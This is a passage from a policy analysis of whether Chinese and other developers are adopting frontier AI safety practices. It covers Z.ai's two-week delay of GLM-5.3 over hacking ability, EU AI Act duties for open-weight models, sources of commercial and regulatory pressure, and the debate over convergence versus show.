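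Z.ai took more care with its next model, GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026 it warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay releasing the parameters by two weeks. During that time, selected security partners would try the model and the company would strengthen its controls (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI as saying that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

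This is the best evidence of substantive adoption in China, because a company delayed a release when it had no published duty to do so. The delay gave defenders time to repair flaws before attackers had the model. But two weeks is a short time to repair thousands of flaws, and many open-source projects depend on volunteers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their best hacking models.

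Z.ai may also have delayed to show officials that it could manage a release responsibly. Reuters reported in July that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, and that the options included barring public release (CNAS (2026)). If that was its motive, Z.ai acted like the closely watched American factories, which kept more of their promises.

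### Open-weight models under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to developers who make a general-purpose model available for download in the EU, even if the model is free. The Act exempts providers of openly licensed models from its documentation duties, but not from its duties on copyright and training-data summaries.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to Tse and colleagues, the EU's rules require providers of these models to run evaluations and adversarial tests, report incidents and protect against cyberattacks, even if the licence is open. The exemption also depends on the licence, and one that restricts commercial use would probably not qualify. Z.ai released a smaller version of GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the model, whereas Moonshot wrote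 its own licence for K3.

A Chinese developer that meets these duties for a model Europeans can download is therefore complying with a law. The EU would struggle to enforce that law against a company with no European office or assets. It could order a model off the market, and hosting websites might remove it, but copies would remain on thousands of computers.

A European firm that builds on such a model takes on duties of its own. The table shows who would be responsible if a company in Munich developed hiring software from a Chinese open-weight model after the high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027.

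| What the Munich company does | Who has the duties for the model | Who has the duties for the hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the model as it is | The Chinese developer | The Munich company |
| Changes the model's abilities or risks significantly | The Munich company, for its changes | The Munich company |
| Uses a model whose maker has clearly excluded the EU | The Munich company | The Munich company |

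The Munich company cannot pass its duties to a developer in Beijing. It has to show that it has managed the risks and that the software is accurate, even if the developer never explained how it trained or tested the model. Tse and colleagues add that nobody has yet settled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model to do harm.

### What could pull these firms

Chinese developers have a commercial reason to document their models because the Munich company needs that information. If two models perform equally well, the company should prefer the one with a full test report, because the report saves it work. But a company that downloads a model for free cannot put pressure on the developer by threatening to cancel an order.

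Paying customers abroad have more influence. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek all sell online access to their models, and a foreign bank could require a safety report as a condition of a contract. The draft Chinese export controls might increase this influence if they push developers from open release towards online services. That shift would also let developers monitor how their models are used, as American frameworks assume they can.

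Companies that host open models could influence the adoption of these norms more than customers do. Most people download open models from a few websites, such as Hugging Face and China's ModelScope, and many businesses rent them from cloud companies. Tse and colleagues call such platforms the natural place for access controls once the developer can no longer control access itself. A large cloud company in Europe could refuse to offer any model without test results. But users can move a model to another host, and modified versions that people re-upload do not reliably keep the original restrictions on use.

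Stock markets are a weaker source of pressure. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, and Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Listed companies must disclose risks that could hurt investors, which may lead managers to ask more questions about safety. But a company can meet this requirement by warning that its model might be misused, without testing how easily it can be misused.

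Domestic standards could do more, since they also reach firms with no foreign customers. In February 2026 CAICT extended its safety tests to the risks of the most advanced models, according to AI Safety in China. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* explains that CAICT works with the Industry Alliance to get companies to take part. The more these tests resemble European or American ones, the easier it is for a Chinese developer to pass both.

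### Developers elsewhere

G42 in Abu Dhabi and Naver in South Korea have published frameworks, but publishing one is not a general pattern among firms in either country. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the open-weight Falcon models, signed the Seoul commitments but had no framework by December 2025. G42 depends on American chips and partners, so it had unusual reasons to look trustworthy abroad.

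South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and includes safety duties for the largest models, so Naver's 2024 framework is better evidence of voluntary adoption than anything it publishes now. No Indian company signed the Seoul commitments, and there is little public evidence that Indian developers test for severe risks. Most of them build smaller models, for which such tests matter less.

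### Convergence or show?

Some observers think that Chinese and Western practices are becoming more alike. According to an article from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, China and the United States are beginning to agree that AI safety is important, and the leaders of DeepSeek and Z.ai have both spoken publicly about safety evaluation. China also has its own reasons for concern. Its networks are exposed to any model that can break into American ones, and its government, which values control, has an obvious interest in keeping AI under human control.

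Sceptics point to the lack of published frameworks and test results. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers described leaving the gravest risks entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity". K3's release supports the sceptics. So does a state-affiliated think tank's study, which found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking (AI Safety in China). But the study's publication also counts slightly against them, because a system that was only a formality would be unlikely to publish such a finding. Weak practice is also not unique to China, since the Institute gave failing grades to xAI and Mistral too.

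The evidence on written commitments favours the sceptics. None of the three Chinese signatories at Seoul met the deadline, and the 2026 guide from Z.ai and Concordia AI recommends practices to developers in general without committing Z.ai to any of them. The evidence for convergence is stronger on hacking, where Z.ai delayed a release by two weeks. But one delay doesn't establish a pattern, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have yet to do the same.

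Even if Chinese developers adopt the same safety practices as firms elsewhere, the norms might not have spread from abroad, because companies that face the same danger can adopt the same precaution independently. In April 2026, two American models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had recorded. Any developer whose own model was approaching that level had reason to test it carefully, regardless of EU or California law.

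There is some evidence of influence. The Industry Alliance's commitments repeat language from the Seoul text, whose drafters had spoken to Chinese companies. The guide from Z.ai and Concordia AI cites the EU's Code and British government research, and thanks participants at workshops in Paris and Shanghai. These contacts show that ideas pass between researchers and officials, but not that the appeal of the European market changed what any Chinese developer did.

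Companies can also use similar words for different aims. The Chinese term *anquan* means both safety and security, so a company's *anquan* team may spend most of its time on forbidden political content. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese experts believe that their country already governs AI more thoroughly than the United States does, and ask why Americans present themselves as leaders on the subject. These experts are unlikely to describe Chinese practice as adopted from abroad.

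If Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 because it feared what hackers would do, a weaker AI Act would not change its mind, but that fear would also be no reason to expect it to adopt European standards on hiring or copyright. If it acted to satisfy the Chinese government, it may stop being cautious when the government does. Officials evidently accepted the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, as Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out, and open models win China users and goodwill abroad. Better evidence that European norms are spreading would be a Chinese developer adopting a measure with no obvious purpose in China, such as publishing a training-data summary in the EU's format for a model that it does not offer in Europe.
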